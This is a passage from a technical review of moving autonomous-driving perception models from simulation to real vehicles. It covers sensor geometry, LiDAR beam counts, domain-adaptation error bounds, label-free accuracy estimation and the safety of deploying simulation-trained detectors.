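These changes are realistic. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved detectors trained on nuScenes to a vehicle with a different camera mounting. The nuScenes cameras sit 1.50 to 1.59 metres above the road, while the new vehicle's camera sits at 1.78 metres and points 3.1 degrees downwards. With that tilt, the car's bottom edge would lie above the centre of the image, where the shortcut gives no distance.

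A network can also estimate distance from a car's height in the image. A car 1.5 metres tall spans 1,500/Z pixels in height at distance Z, and this hardly changes when the camera moves up or tilts slightly. But it changes with the focal length, so in the second row of the table both cues give the same wrong distance. The size cue also gives wrong distances when cars differ in height from those in training. A car 1.8 metres tall at 30 metres spans 60 pixels, and a network trained on 1.5-metre cars would place it at 25 metres.

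Real detectors seem to use a mixture of cues. On the vehicle with the higher camera, Zhu and colleagues' two detectors placed cars up to 10 metres away at 92% and 94% of their true distance, after correction for other differences between the cameras. A detector using only the height shortcut would place them at between 84% and 89%, so the two detectors erred in the expected direction but by less.

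### What changes for a LiDAR

Moving a LiDAR changes the heights of the points relative to the sensor, but it doesn't stretch the scene, because a LiDAR measures distance directly. If the sensor sits 1.8 metres above the road, the roof of a 1.5-metre car is 0.3 metres below it. On a small robot with the sensor at 0.8 metres, the same roof is 0.7 metres above it. A developer can correct the heights by adding the known mounting height, but the lower sensor still records less of the roof and more of the sides.

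A LiDAR with fewer beams records fewer points on each object. If a LiDAR spreads 64 beams evenly over 40 degrees, neighbouring beams are about 0.6 degrees apart. A car 1.5 metres tall at 30 metres spans about 2.9 degrees vertically, so it gets four or five rows of points. With 16 beams over the same 40 degrees, it gets one row. This matters commercially because developers often prefer sparse, cheaper LiDARs for real applications (Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger, 2025). Sensors also differ in how they record intensity and multiple echoes.

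### A simulated car with the cameras of nuScenes

Copying the real sensors in the simulator is one way to isolate the step from simulation to reality. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA. They filled them with traffic from 800 real scenarios, which a trained detector had extracted from roadside cameras. This puts the data at about level 3 on the scale of real-data use. They gave a virtual car cameras configured like those of nuScenes and trained BEVFormer, a detector that combines several camera images into a map seen from above.

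| Training data | Test data | Vehicle detection score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveE2E | DriveE2E | 63.2 |
| Real nuScenes | Real nuScenes | 59.1 |
| DriveE2E | Real nuScenes | 12.9 |

Matching the camera layout was not enough. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to a sensor gap and an environment gap, and say the sensor gap is dominant. Their sensor gap covers image processing, compression, resolution and frame rate as well as the lens and field of view. However, they report no experiment that separates the effects of the two gaps. The training scenes all show intersections in Beijing, and the test scenes show Boston and Singapore. Rendering and labelling rules also differ.

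A detector trained on real images can do just as badly when the cameras change. Zhu and colleagues cite a small BEVFormer, trained on real nuScenes images, that scored 14.9 on cars in the Lyft dataset and 5.4 in Waymo's. The tests are not directly comparable, but moving from simulated to real images with similar cameras seems to hurt performance about as much as moving between real vehicles with different cameras.

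### Beam count compared with the step from simulation

*OLISTER* (Yücedağ, 2025), a master's thesis at Michigan State University, measured both steps for LiDAR with the same detector. Yücedağ put four simulated LiDARs with 16, 32, 64 and 128 beams at the same point on a CARLA vehicle, so all four recorded identical scenes. The sensor position was the same as in nuScenes (level 1). The real data came from nuScenes, recorded with a 32-beam LiDAR, and from a vehicle of the company ADASTEC with a 128-beam roof LiDAR. Yücedağ trained CenterPoint on each set to detect cars, pedestrians and motorcycles, without using intensity. The table shows mAP.

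| Training scans | Simulated, 16 beams | Simulated, 128 beams | Real nuScenes | Real ADASTEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 16 beams | 84.0 | 66.8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Simulated, 32 beams | 77.1 | 93.4 | 11.5 | 19.2 |
| Simulated, 64 beams | 66.2 | 97.3 | 12.5 | 22.3 |
| Simulated, 128 beams | 55.4 | 97.2 | 10.1 | 22.0 |
| Real nuScenes | 55.7 | 67.7 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Real ADASTEC | 39.0 | 52.6 | 16.2 | 54.2 |

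Yücedağ concludes that moving from simulation to reality lowers a detector's score far more than changing the LiDAR resolution does. This is right, but the thesis exaggerates the difference by measuring the drop from the detector's own score in simulation. Measured that way, the detector trained on 32 simulated beams loses 83 points on nuScenes, but it scores 39 points below a detector trained on nuScenes. By this second kind of comparison, the worst change of resolution, from 128 beams to 16, lowers the score by 29 points, while going from 32 beams to 16 lowers it by only 7.

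The results on the two real vehicles suggest different conclusions about how much of the loss comes from simulation. On nuScenes, a detector trained on data from the ADASTEC vehicle scores 34 points lower than one trained on nuScenes, almost as large a gap as for the simulation-trained detectors. On the ADASTEC vehicle, the detector trained on nuScenes loses less than 5 points despite the very different LiDAR, while the simulation-trained ones lose at least 32. Yücedağ attributes the small loss to the complexity and diversity of nuScenes. Training on real data therefore doesn't guarantee good results on a new vehicle, but nuScenes data worked much better than data from this simulator.

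Judging by the scores for each class, the simulated beams were probably not the main fault. On the ADASTEC scans, the detector trained on 128 simulated beams reached an AP of 50.6 for pedestrians but only 4.6 for cars. Poorly simulated beams should lower the pedestrian score at least as much as the car score, because a pedestrian returns fewer points. Some known faults of CARLA, such as closed windows and oversized boxes, mainly affect cars. CARLA also didn't distinguish cars from trucks and buses in these data, so the detector couldn't learn to exclude trucks from the car class.

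### A pavement robot and the size of cars

*UADA3D* (Wozniak, Hansson and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger change of vehicle. The target was a delivery robot that drives on pavements in Europe and has a 16-beam LiDAR. Everything it had to detect was within 15 metres, while objects in the car datasets are typically 20 to 30 metres away.

Before any adaptation, *UADA3D* trained CenterPoint on LiDAR-CS, a simulated dataset that offers several beam counts, and on two real car datasets. It shifted every scan vertically to put the ground at height zero, which removes the simplest effect of the robot's low sensor. The table gives the mAP it reports over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists on the robot's real scans. The last column measures box overlap from above, ignoring height.

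| Training scans | mAP in 3D | mAP from above |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 64 beams | 5.4 | 26.0 |
| Simulated, 32 beams | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Simulated, 16 beams | 15.1 | 34.0 |
| Real KITTI, 64 beams | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| Real nuScenes, 32 beams | 7.5 | 33.4 |
| Real scans from the robot | 48.4 | 59.5 |

In the top-down scores, training on simulated scans with the right number of beams did as well as training on either real car dataset. All three scored about 25 points lower than training on the robot's own scans. For this robot, the change of vehicle and surroundings seems to matter more than whether the training scans were real. The score for 32 simulated beams was very low for no obvious reason, so scores did not change smoothly with beam count.

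Simulation does less well in the 3D column, largely because of vertical errors. For vehicles alone, the detector trained on 64 simulated beams scored 1.1 in 3D and 48.2 from above. It found vehicles in roughly the right places but gave their boxes the wrong height or vertical position. A second detector, IA-SSD, did badly on vehicles by both measures.

Wozniak and colleagues then adapted the detectors using unlabelled scans from the robot, which raised the 3D score for 16 simulated beams from 15.1 to 41.5. The adapted detectors were therefore no longer trained only in simulation.

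Car sizes also differ from place to place, a problem unrelated to simulation. Wozniak and colleagues cite *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), by Wang and others, on the loss of accuracy caused by variations in object size. They note that nuScenes, Waymo and LiDAR-CS contain large American-sized vehicles, while the cars in KITTI and around their robot are smaller, so they randomly rescaled the objects in their training scans.

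Size is also relatively easy to correct after training. Many detectors start from template boxes, called anchors, and adjust them to fit each object. Eskandar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D*, reports that changing the anchor size at test time greatly improved scores in new locations without retraining. Differences in labelling rules are harder to separate from size, and they led to *ParisLuco3D*, a dataset for testing LiDAR models across sensors and places.

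### Moving released driving models to new vehicles

Zhu and colleagues, from Toyota and the University of North Texas, studied what is needed to move a published model to another vehicle. They tested only models trained on real data, so their results show the effect of changing vehicles but not of moving from simulation to real data.

StreamPETR and Sparse4D, two camera detectors trained on nuScenes, were tested on three real set-ups with one, four and five cameras. The score, mAP, counts a detection as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true one, and averages the results over distances from 0.5 to 4 metres. With five cameras, StreamPETR reached an mAP of only 4.1 for vehicles, even though it had been given the correct position and focal length of every camera.

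Zhu and colleagues made three corrections without any labels or retraining:

1. They redrew each image as a nuScenes camera with its narrower field of view would have recorded it. The mAP rose to 20.0.
2. They fed the network noise and scrambled photographs and found a pattern in its internal features that depended mostly on the image row. They stretched this pattern below the horizon to suit the new camera height. The mAP rose to 20.7.
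3. StreamPETR remembers earlier images, and it had learned from images half a second apart. The new vehicle recorded ten a second, so its memory covered too short a time. Using memories spaced half a second apart raised the mAP to 42.0.

More than half of the gain came from timing rather than the view, although the contribution of each change may depend on the order in which they were made. A team that simulates the right camera positions but the wrong frame rate could lose a lot of accuracy and mistakenly suspect the rendering.

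Sparse4D, which uses the calibration to project 3D reference points into each image, depended less on the corrections. With one camera, it scored 39.2 before them and 46.7 after, while StreamPETR went from 1.4 to 47.5 on the same vehicle. The choice of detector can therefore matter more than the change of camera. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a detector on data from their own vehicles for comparison, so it isn't clear how much accuracy is still missing after the corrections.

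The corrections also reduced collisions in simulated drives with replayed traffic, where a planning program relied on StreamPETR's detections. The share of drives with a collision that was the vehicle's fault fell from 25.8% to 15.2%. It was 6.9% when the program was given the true positions of all visible objects.

Zhu and colleagues also moved a camera-based planner to a new vehicle, but it needed further training on recordings from that vehicle. The usual training raised its score on recorded drives from 0.698 to 0.809 but lowered its success rate in interactive simulated drives from 82.2% to 78.1%. The planner had learned to start each planned path slightly too fast, and the error added up as it replanned. Training that exposed the planner to the results of its own speed raised the success rate to 95.2%. The simulated drives lasted only 4 seconds each and used generated video, so they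 are weak evidence about real roads.

### Varying the sensor in simulation

A simulator can record a scene from any position, so a developer could choose a new camera height, tilt and focal length for every training image. The shortcut Z = 1,500/y would then fail during training, and the network would have to learn something more general.

In Tobin and colleagues' tabletop test and Yan and colleagues' stereo test, accuracy fell when the training cameras varied less. For road vehicles, the best evidence of this effect comes from detectors trained on real images. Zhu and colleagues report that *CoIn3D* (2026), which retrains a detector on nuScenes with synthesised camera views, raised mAP on Waymo from 4.0 to 38.1, compared with 55.2 for training on Waymo. They list *UniDrive* (2025) among the earlier methods for moving detectors between camera set-ups, most of which change the training.

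Training with random camera positions alone can leave distance ambiguous. If a car's bottom edge is 50 pixels below the image centre, the car is 30 metres away for a camera 1.5 metres above the road but 45 metres away for one at 2.25 metres. The network needs the calibration as an input, or enough clues in the image to work it out. Calibration without varied camera positions also seems to be insufficient. StreamPETR had the right calibration for the new vehicle but had trained on cameras at nearly constant heights, so its training data showed little of how height affects distance.

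The LiDAR evidence for varying the simulated sensor is less encouraging. In Yücedağ's test, increasing the number of simulated beams from 16 to 128 changed the score on nuScenes by less than 3 points. If no single beam count works, training on a mixture of them is unlikely to help much. DriveE2E found a similar problem with cameras, as its detector failed on real images even when the simulated cameras matched the real ones. Varying the sensor can only remove errors caused by the sensor's geometry, and something else kept the scores low in both cases.

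If the developer knows the target vehicle, copying its sensors in simulation is simpler than randomising them. In Wozniak and colleagues' test, changing the simulated LiDAR from 64 beams to the robot's 16 nearly tripled CenterPoint's 3D score. Randomisation makes more sense for a model that has to run on many vehicles, or on one whose sensors may shift in use. None of these studies tested this directly by training a detector in simulation, once with fixed sensors and once with varied ones, and running both versions on several real vehicles.

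## Whether transfer can be predicted without labelled real data

A developer often has real recordings from the target vehicle long before anyone labels them. If the developer could use these unlabelled recordings to predict a simulation-trained model's accuracy on real data, they could avoid most of the labelling. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) introduced this problem as automatic model evaluation, using a handwritten-digit classifier as its example.

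### An upper limit on the real error

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a limit on the error of a yes-or-no classifier that learns from one kind of data and then has to work on another. For simulated and real images, it reads:

real error ≤ simulated error + d/2 + λ

The simulated error is the share of simulated images that the model gets wrong, which is easy to measure.

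The divergence d measures how different the simulated and real images are for this type of model. Two models of the type may disagree with each other on 5% of the simulated images and 25% of the real ones, a difference of 0.2. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all possible pairs of models, so it lies between 0 and 2.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of simulated and real error that any single model of this type can reach. If the model with the lowest sum is wrong on 1% of simulated images and 3% of real ones, λ is 4%.

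The proof is short. Let h be the trained model and g the model that reaches λ.

1. If h is wrong about a real image, then either g is wrong too or the two disagree. The real error of h is therefore at most the real error of g plus their disagreement on real images.
2. By the definition of d, their disagreement on real images is at most their disagreement on simulated images plus d/2.
3. If they disagree on a simulated image, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement there is at most the sum of their simulated errors.

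Adding the steps together gives the bound, because the two errors of g sum to λ.

### Identical images with different labels

Suppose a model has to decide whether an image patch contains a car. Half the patches show empty road, 30% show a clearly visible car, and 20% show a car almost entirely hidden behind another. The simulated patches are exact copies of the real ones. Like the software for Synscapes, the simulator labels the hidden cars, but human annotators skip them.

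A model that follows the simulator's rule perfectly has a simulated error of 0, and the divergence is also 0 because the simulated and real images are the same. But the model is wrong on 20% of the real patches. λ is also 20%, since any answer for a hidden car is wrong under one of the two rules. The bound is therefore 0 + 0 + 20% = 20%, which equals the model's real error.

A team without real labels can measure only the two zeros. It would get the same zeros if the annotators followed the simulator's rule and the model made no errors. No analysis of the unlabelled images can distinguish the two cases.

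Transfer can also fail when the labelling rule is the same everywhere. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) placed training and test points alternately along a line. Every training point has the label 0 and every test point the label 1, so one rule labels both sets correctly. As the points get closer together, the measured divergence shrinks towards zero, but a classifier that has learned to answer 0 is still wrong about nearly every test point. The researchers proved that, for any learning method without labels from the test data, neither a small divergence nor the existence of a good joint model guarantees success.

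### Why the bound is usually too loose

A team could assume that λ is small and use the rest of the bound. To estimate the divergence, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues suggest training another classifier to tell simulated images from real ones. The fewer mistakes it makes, the larger the divergence. A modern network can usually tell renders from photographs easily, which pushes d/2 close to 1. The bound then allows a real error of up to 100%, so it doesn't help predict transfer.

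The full theorem also adds a margin because the team estimates d from a limited number of images. The margin is 4√((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled images of each kind and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. For neural networks, it grows at least as fast as the number of parameters. If V is one million, which is small for a current network, the team would need about 80 billion images of each kind to reduce the margin to 10 points.

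Later bounds have similar problems. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) reviews 25 of them. It lists 22 as containing a term that nobody can estimate without labels from the target data, and none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four bounds on the error of networks that classified digits or X-rays, and at first all four were above 100%.

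Some bounds became tight when the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for measuring the network's complexity. But they had chosen favourable tasks, in which an input has the same label in both domains and every target input could also occur in the training domain. The first condition doesn't hold if simulated and real data are labelled by different rules, and the second doesn't hold if the renderer can't produce the images a real camera would.

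### Image realism as a predictor

Simulator developers often judge their images with a realism score. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores correlate with how a detector behaves. A NeRF, or neural radiance field, is a network fitted to photographs of one scene that can then render it from new viewpoints. They recreated held-out nuScenes images with NeuRAD, a NeRF method, so each render had a real counterpart. They left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving data could handle lens flare and water spray.

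They then ran detectors trained on real images on both versions. They measured detection agreement much as Manivasagam and colleagues did for LiDAR, but also swapped the roles of the two versions and averaged the scores. Agreement was 77 out of 100 for BEVFormer, 55 for PETR and 46 for FCOS3D. In poor renders, BEVFormer missed even nearby cars.

For BEVFormer, agreement across the recorded sequences correlated with four realism scores. The correlation was 0.49 for PSNR, which measures pixel errors, and 0.50 for SSIM, which compares local structure. It was −0.66 for LPIPS, which compares two images through the features of a pre-trained network, and −0.67 for FID, which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images. These last two correlations are negative because lower LPIPS and FID values are better.

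LPIPS and FID can be used to flag a bad render but not to estimate accuracy, because a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in agreement unexplained. Lindström and colleagues nevertheless call them strong indicators. The test compares sequences made with one renderer, so it doesn't show that a simulator with a better FID produces better training data than one with a worse FID.

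Other evidence is less favourable to realism scores. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lambertenghi and Stocco in which quality scores for translated images did not consistently track perception performance. The point clouds in Chen and Kuo's LiDAR competition entry consisted mostly of randomly placed points, but they got almost the same realism score as real scans.

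### Accuracy on simulated tests

A model that has learned the simulator's faults will still score well on a simulated test set that has the same faults. This happened when Marcus and colleagues used LiDAR intensity, which raised their scores on CARLA's hard cases but lowered them on real data from KITTI.

Lindström and colleagues' results show a similar effect with cameras. They trained their detectors further in three ways to improve their performance on renders, then tested every version on real and rendered images. Each cell shows mAP on real images, then on rendered ones.

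| Further training | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 / 13.5 | 38.6 / 20.2 | 38.4 / 29.1 |
| Real images with added noise, blur and colour changes | 32.5 / 13.5 | 34.0 / 20.4 | 38.9 / 31.0 |
| Some real images replaced with renders | 31.2 / 23.5 | 35.1 / 29.3 | 38.5 / 31.7 |
| Real images restyled to look like renders | 32.5 / 24.5 | 31.4 / 26.1 | 37.5 / 33.0 |

Without further training, PETR and BEVFormer are equally accurate on real images but 9 points apart on rendered ones. Choosing the version of each detector with the highest rendered score would lower real mAP by 3.5 points for PETR and 1.4 for BEVFormer, but would not lower it for FCOS3D. The rendered score mostly shows how robust a detector is to this renderer.

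All of these detectors were trained on real data, so their real accuracy was never in much doubt. The simulated score of a detector trained only in simulation is probably an even weaker guide to its real accuracy.

### The model's own confidence

A model's confidence in its answers often drops on unfamiliar images, and several methods use this drop to estimate accuracy. The simplest takes the average confidence on the unlabelled images as the predicted accuracy. Another, average thresholded confidence, first sets a threshold using labelled simulated images. If the model classifies 90% of them correctly, the threshold is set so that its confidence exceeds the threshold on 90% of them. If its confidence exceeds the same threshold on 70% of the real images, the predicted real accuracy is 70%.

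*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) compares four such methods with a new one, DIS², on 11 image-classification benchmarks. The table leaves out networks trained to make the two domains look alike. An estimate is "safe" if the true error is no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average error of the estimate (points) | Safe estimates (%) | Average excess when accuracy was overestimated (points) |
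|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12 | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17 | 12.2 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30 | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26 | 8.5 |
| DIS² | 15.0 | 99 | 0.1 |
| DIS² without its sampling margin | 8.3 | 76 | 7.2 |

The confidence methods' accuracy estimates are off by 7 to 11 points on average, and they are too high in at least 70% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that the overestimate grows as the true accuracy falls. The estimates would therefore be most misleading for models that have failed to transfer.

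These results are for classifiers. Confidence is less informative for detectors because a missed object gets no confidence score. A detector that finds only the easy half of the pedestrians can still give every box it draws a high score. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), research on moving detectors between domains seldom reports calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of detections that are correct.

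### Searching for a model that disagrees

DIS² measures how much another classifier can disagree with the one model that the team wants to use, rather than the largest disagreement between any two models. It trains this second classifier, the critic, on the first model's features or outputs. The critic has to agree with the model on simulated images and disagree with it as often as possible on real ones. If a simple critic can do both, the simulated data don't rule out the model being wrong about many real images.

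Suppose the model has a simulated error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of simulated images and 34% of real ones. The estimated upper limit on the real error is 5 + (34 − 4) = 35%. With 10,000 images of each kind and an accepted 1% chance that the limit does not hold, the sampling margin adds 3.4 points, for a total of about 38%.

The method assumes that the true labels don't produce a larger gap in disagreement than the critic does. This assumption nearly always held on the 11 benchmarks, but it fails in the example with the hidden cars. The real and simulated patches there are identical, so every critic disagrees with the model equally often on both. DIS² would put the limit on the error near 0, while the true error is 20%.

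Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that training a critic with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can fail to find the strongest critic even with unlimited data, which would make the resulting limit too low. Their replacement loss produced more disagreement than existing losses in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

DIS² estimates are also less often safe for networks trained to represent simulated and real images similarly, because this training makes it harder for a critic to treat the two differently. For these networks, the share of safe estimates fell from 99% to 75%.

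### Agreement between models and stable boxes

A team can also train several models and count how often they agree on real images. Rosenfeld and Garg cite *Agreement-on-the-line* (Baek et al., 2022) among the methods that predict accuracy surprisingly well on average but don't show when a particular prediction is unreliable.

Agreement between detectors is a risky measure of transfer when all of them were trained in simulation, because they can all learn the same fault. For example, five detectors trained on CARLA's full-size boxes may all draw boxes too large for KITTI's labels. They would agree closely on every car, but most of their boxes could still fail the 0.7 overlap threshold.

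*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) argues that a change in the input images is too narrow a basis for predicting detection accuracy, which also depends on object scale, occlusion and background clutter. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) proposes switching off some of a detector's internal features at random and measuring how far its boxes move. Detectors whose boxes move little tend to have a high mean average precision (mAP).

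This second method needs many labelled test sets from other places to convert stability into a predicted mAP. For vehicles, the regression was fitted to 450 labelled sets, all altered versions of nine datasets, and then predicted mAP on a tenth. A team with only simulated labels would have to fit the regression in simulation and hope that it also holds on real data. A detector could also be perfectly stable and still be wrong, for example by always drawing its boxes slightly too large.

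### Same output, different evidence

A model can give the same answer for a real image and a simulated one while using different features in each. A steering network might follow the lane markings in a photograph and the edge of the sky in the matching render. A test that compares only the outputs would not reveal this.

Safaei and colleagues looked for such cases with 96 KITTI photographs and their counterparts in Virtual KITTI 2, which copies KITTI's camera path frame by frame. They trained ten diffusion models, each guided by a map of the scene, and used each one to generate a synthetic version of all 96 scenes. They then gave the real and synthetic images to three frozen networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines.

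Their method finds the parts of an image that decide the output:

1. It changes the pixels little by little until the network's output has moved by about a set amount, while keeping the total change small.
2. It records how much each pixel changed and averages the changes over a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The cells with large changes hold the decisive evidence.
3. It does this for the real image and the synthetic one, and takes the mean squared difference between the two grids.

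The rank correlations between output agreement and the difference between the grids were close to zero. They would be close to −1 if matching outputs implied matching evidence. The last column comes from 60 pairs in two scenes that the generators were not trained on.

| Network | Correlation in the main test (95% interval) | Correlation in the other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 (+0.10 to +0.34) | −0.07 |
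| Drivable area | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 (−0.19 to +0.02) | −0.02 |

Visual similarity was mostly no better as a predictor. The correlation with LPIPS stayed between −0.22 and 0.22. The main exception was the drivable-area network in the two other scenes, where a higher SSIM went with a smaller difference in evidence (correlation −0.41).

Safaei and colleagues also found that 426 of 2,880 cases (14.8%) ranked well on appearance and output but badly on evidence. Unrelated rankings would have produced 13.5%, so these cases are hardly more common than chance. The ranking is also relative, so a bad rank on evidence doesn't necessarily mean that an image has a serious mismatch.

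A near-zero correlation could mean that the measure of evidence is mostly noise. To check this, Safaei and colleagues trained one copy of the steering network to read a small patch whose brightness encoded the steering angle, and another to keep using the road. Both copies matched the original network's output equally well. By the measure, the evidence used by the copy that read the patch differed from the original's 2.1 times as much as the other copy's did, so the measure did detect a known case of reliance on the wrong evidence. They couldn't build a similar check for the other two networks.

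The measure is unreliable for the steering and lane-line networks. When Safaei and colleagues calculated the evidence with a second method, its ranking of the images correlated strongly with the first method's for drivable area (0.87) but barely for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). Noise in the measure may therefore explain some of the weak results, but probably not the one for drivable area.

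The main test covers only three scenes, and all the images come from single cameras. Safaei and colleagues used pretrained versions of the three networks instead of training them in simulation, and they compared outputs with each other rather than with labels. Their results therefore don't show that matching evidence predicts real accuracy. They support the narrower conclusion that similar outputs on matched images are weak evidence that a model will behave the same way on new ones.

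### Simulated tests compared with physical ones

Running the whole vehicle in a simulator tests more than comparing single images, but the results don't always carry over to physical vehicles. Safaei and colleagues cite Haq and colleagues (2021), who found that tests on recorded data can give different results from tests in which the network controls the vehicle. Safaei and colleagues also cite Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) as evidence that virtual test results transfer to physical vehicles only to a limited extent.

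How well simulator results carry over to the real world can also depend on what the team measures. In Lee and colleagues' robot trial, the simulator predicted the success rate much better than the collision rate.

### How many real labels an estimate needs

The number of labels needed depends on the model, but basic statistics gives a minimum. If a detector finds a share p of n independently chosen real objects, the 95% margin on that share is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). For a detector that finds about 80% of pedestrians, the margin is about ±8 percentage points with 100 labelled pedestrians and ±2.5 points with 1,000.

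| Margin (points) | Labelled pedestrians |
|---|---|
| ±10 | 61 |
| ±5 | 246 |
| ±2 | 1,537 |

A few hundred labelled objects per class are therefore enough to tell whether transfer has broadly worked. Rare classes may have too few for this. The Hannover test scans in the UrbanTwin challenge contain only 25 labelled buses, which would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points at the same detection rate. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of objects requires testing it on about 300 objects with no misses.

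The objects also have to be independent, and those in successive video frames are not. If the results for different views of the same pedestrian have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 views give about as much information as two independent ones. Labelling one view each of 246 pedestrians from many drives is therefore better than labelling 246 frames from one street. The estimate also applies only to the conditions in the sample, so labels from sunny days are weak evidence of accuracy at night.

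A small labelled set is more useful if the team reports more than mAP. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* suggests measuring separately how many objects the detector proposes, how well it classifies them when given the correct boxes, and how accurately it places the boxes. These measurements would distinguish a detector that misses cars from one that draws its boxes too large.

### What unlabelled recordings can reveal

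Unlabelled recordings can prove that at least one of two classifiers makes errors, because whenever they give different answers for the same image, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of real images, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them has an error rate of 15% or more. This holds for any simulator and any labelling rule. Low disagreement doesn't prove that either classifier works, because both may be wrong in the same way.

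Critics can also help detect harmful changes in the input data. Marchant and colleagues used their loss in an existing statistical test for such changes, and the test detected them more often than it did with the earlier loss.

A team can also spot many sensor faults without labels, such as the tilt and empty returns of the Los Angeles LiDAR. It can compare point density, image brightness or frame rate between simulated and real data before paying for annotation.

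Unlabelled recordings can help a team decide what to label. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) mentions active evaluation, a method for cases where a small number of labels can be obtained. The team might label more of the images on which its models disagree, since the models are likely to make errors there. It then has to correct for this selection, or the model will look worse than it is. If these images are ten times as likely to be chosen as the others, each should count a tenth as much in the estimate.

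## Safety of deploying a simulation-trained model unchanged

A few hundred labelled objects can show whether a model has broadly transferred to real data, but deploying it in a driverless vehicle requires evidence about much rarer failures. A simulation-trained model deployed unchanged has not been trained on real data that could correct its mistakes, so the team depends entirely on testing to find the simulator's errors.

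### Why a missed object is hard to notice

Software can detect many vehicle faults. If a broken cable interrupts a signal, for example, the software can stop the car. But when a detector misses a pedestrian, its list of objects is only shorter, and the planning software can't distinguish this from a road with no pedestrian on it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists missed detections among the hazards that can arise "without system faults".

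The detector's confidence is an unreliable warning of errors, because it can be high for objects unlike anything in the training data. A typical classifier gives each class it knows a raw score, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If an object scores 6 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for background, the confidence in "car" is e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰), or 99%. This calculation only compares the known classes with one another and doesn't measure whether the object resembles any of them. A horse-drawn carriage could get 99% as a car, or 99% as background, in which case the vehicle would drive on as if nothing were there.

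Even ordinary objects are unfamiliar to a simulation-trained model if nobody put them in the simulator. The digital twins in the UrbanTwin competition, for instance, did not include walking pedestrians.

Average scores can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a test contains 9,500 cars and 500 pedestrians, and a detector misses 10 of the cars and 100 of the pedestrians. It has found 98.9% of all objects but only 80% of the pedestrians. Its detection rate for pedestrians at night may be much lower still.

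### When one simulator supplies both training and test data

A developer who trains and tests a detector in the same simulator can't discover what the simulator leaves out. If the simulator contains no wheelchair users, the detector never learns to recognise them, and testing won't reveal that failure.

If a simulator can't produce a share q of real encounters, and a detector misses a share b of those and a share a of the rest, its miss rate on real encounters is (1 − q)a + qb. A test in the same simulator can measure only a, and even that requires the simulated objects to look enough like real ones.

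Suppose 2% of real pedestrians are of a kind missing from the simulator, and the detector misses half of them but nobody else, so its real miss rate is 1%. It could still pass a million simulated encounters without a miss, which would seem to show a miss rate below 3 in a million. More simulated tests without a miss would lower that bound, but the real miss rate would still be 1%.

A second simulator can reveal the problem only if it doesn't have the same omission. Two simulators with different graphics engines may use pedestrian models from the same supplier or both treat car windows as solid. Replaying real scenes in simulation is a better check, but Safaei and colleagues found that similar outputs on matched real and simulated images are weak evidence that a model uses the same features in both. Trials on a physical vehicle can also miss perception errors, because steering corrections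 can hide them.

Failing a simulated test is more informative than passing one. If a detector misses simulated cyclists in low sun, the team can look for the same failure in real recordings. Faulty rendering may have caused the miss, but checking takes little effort.

### The case for simulating rare hazards

Simulation helps most where real data are scarce and dangerous to collect, as with road debris. *HazardNet* (Choe, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a traffic-safety estimate of 200,000 debris-related crashes between 2011 and 2014, with 39,000 injuries and 500 deaths. Yet the researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, found debris recordings extremely hard to collect, even with access to data from millions of customers' vehicles. A recording vehicle that meets debris has to stop or swerve, which is dangerous on a motorway.

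A simulator can put a mattress in the lane at any distance, at night and in fog, without risk to anyone. It can also show the moments before a collision with a child, which no responsible team would stage with a real child.

In simulation, the developer also controls how often each condition occurs. Choe and colleagues note that most recorded driving takes place on straight roads in clear daytime weather, even when a team tries to balance its data. A developer could instead simulate ten kinds of debris in five types of weather, at four times of day and five distances. That gives 1,000 combinations, and 100 images of each would make a training set of 100,000, smaller than some existing synthetic datasets. Changing one condition at a time also helps find the point at which a detector starts to fail.

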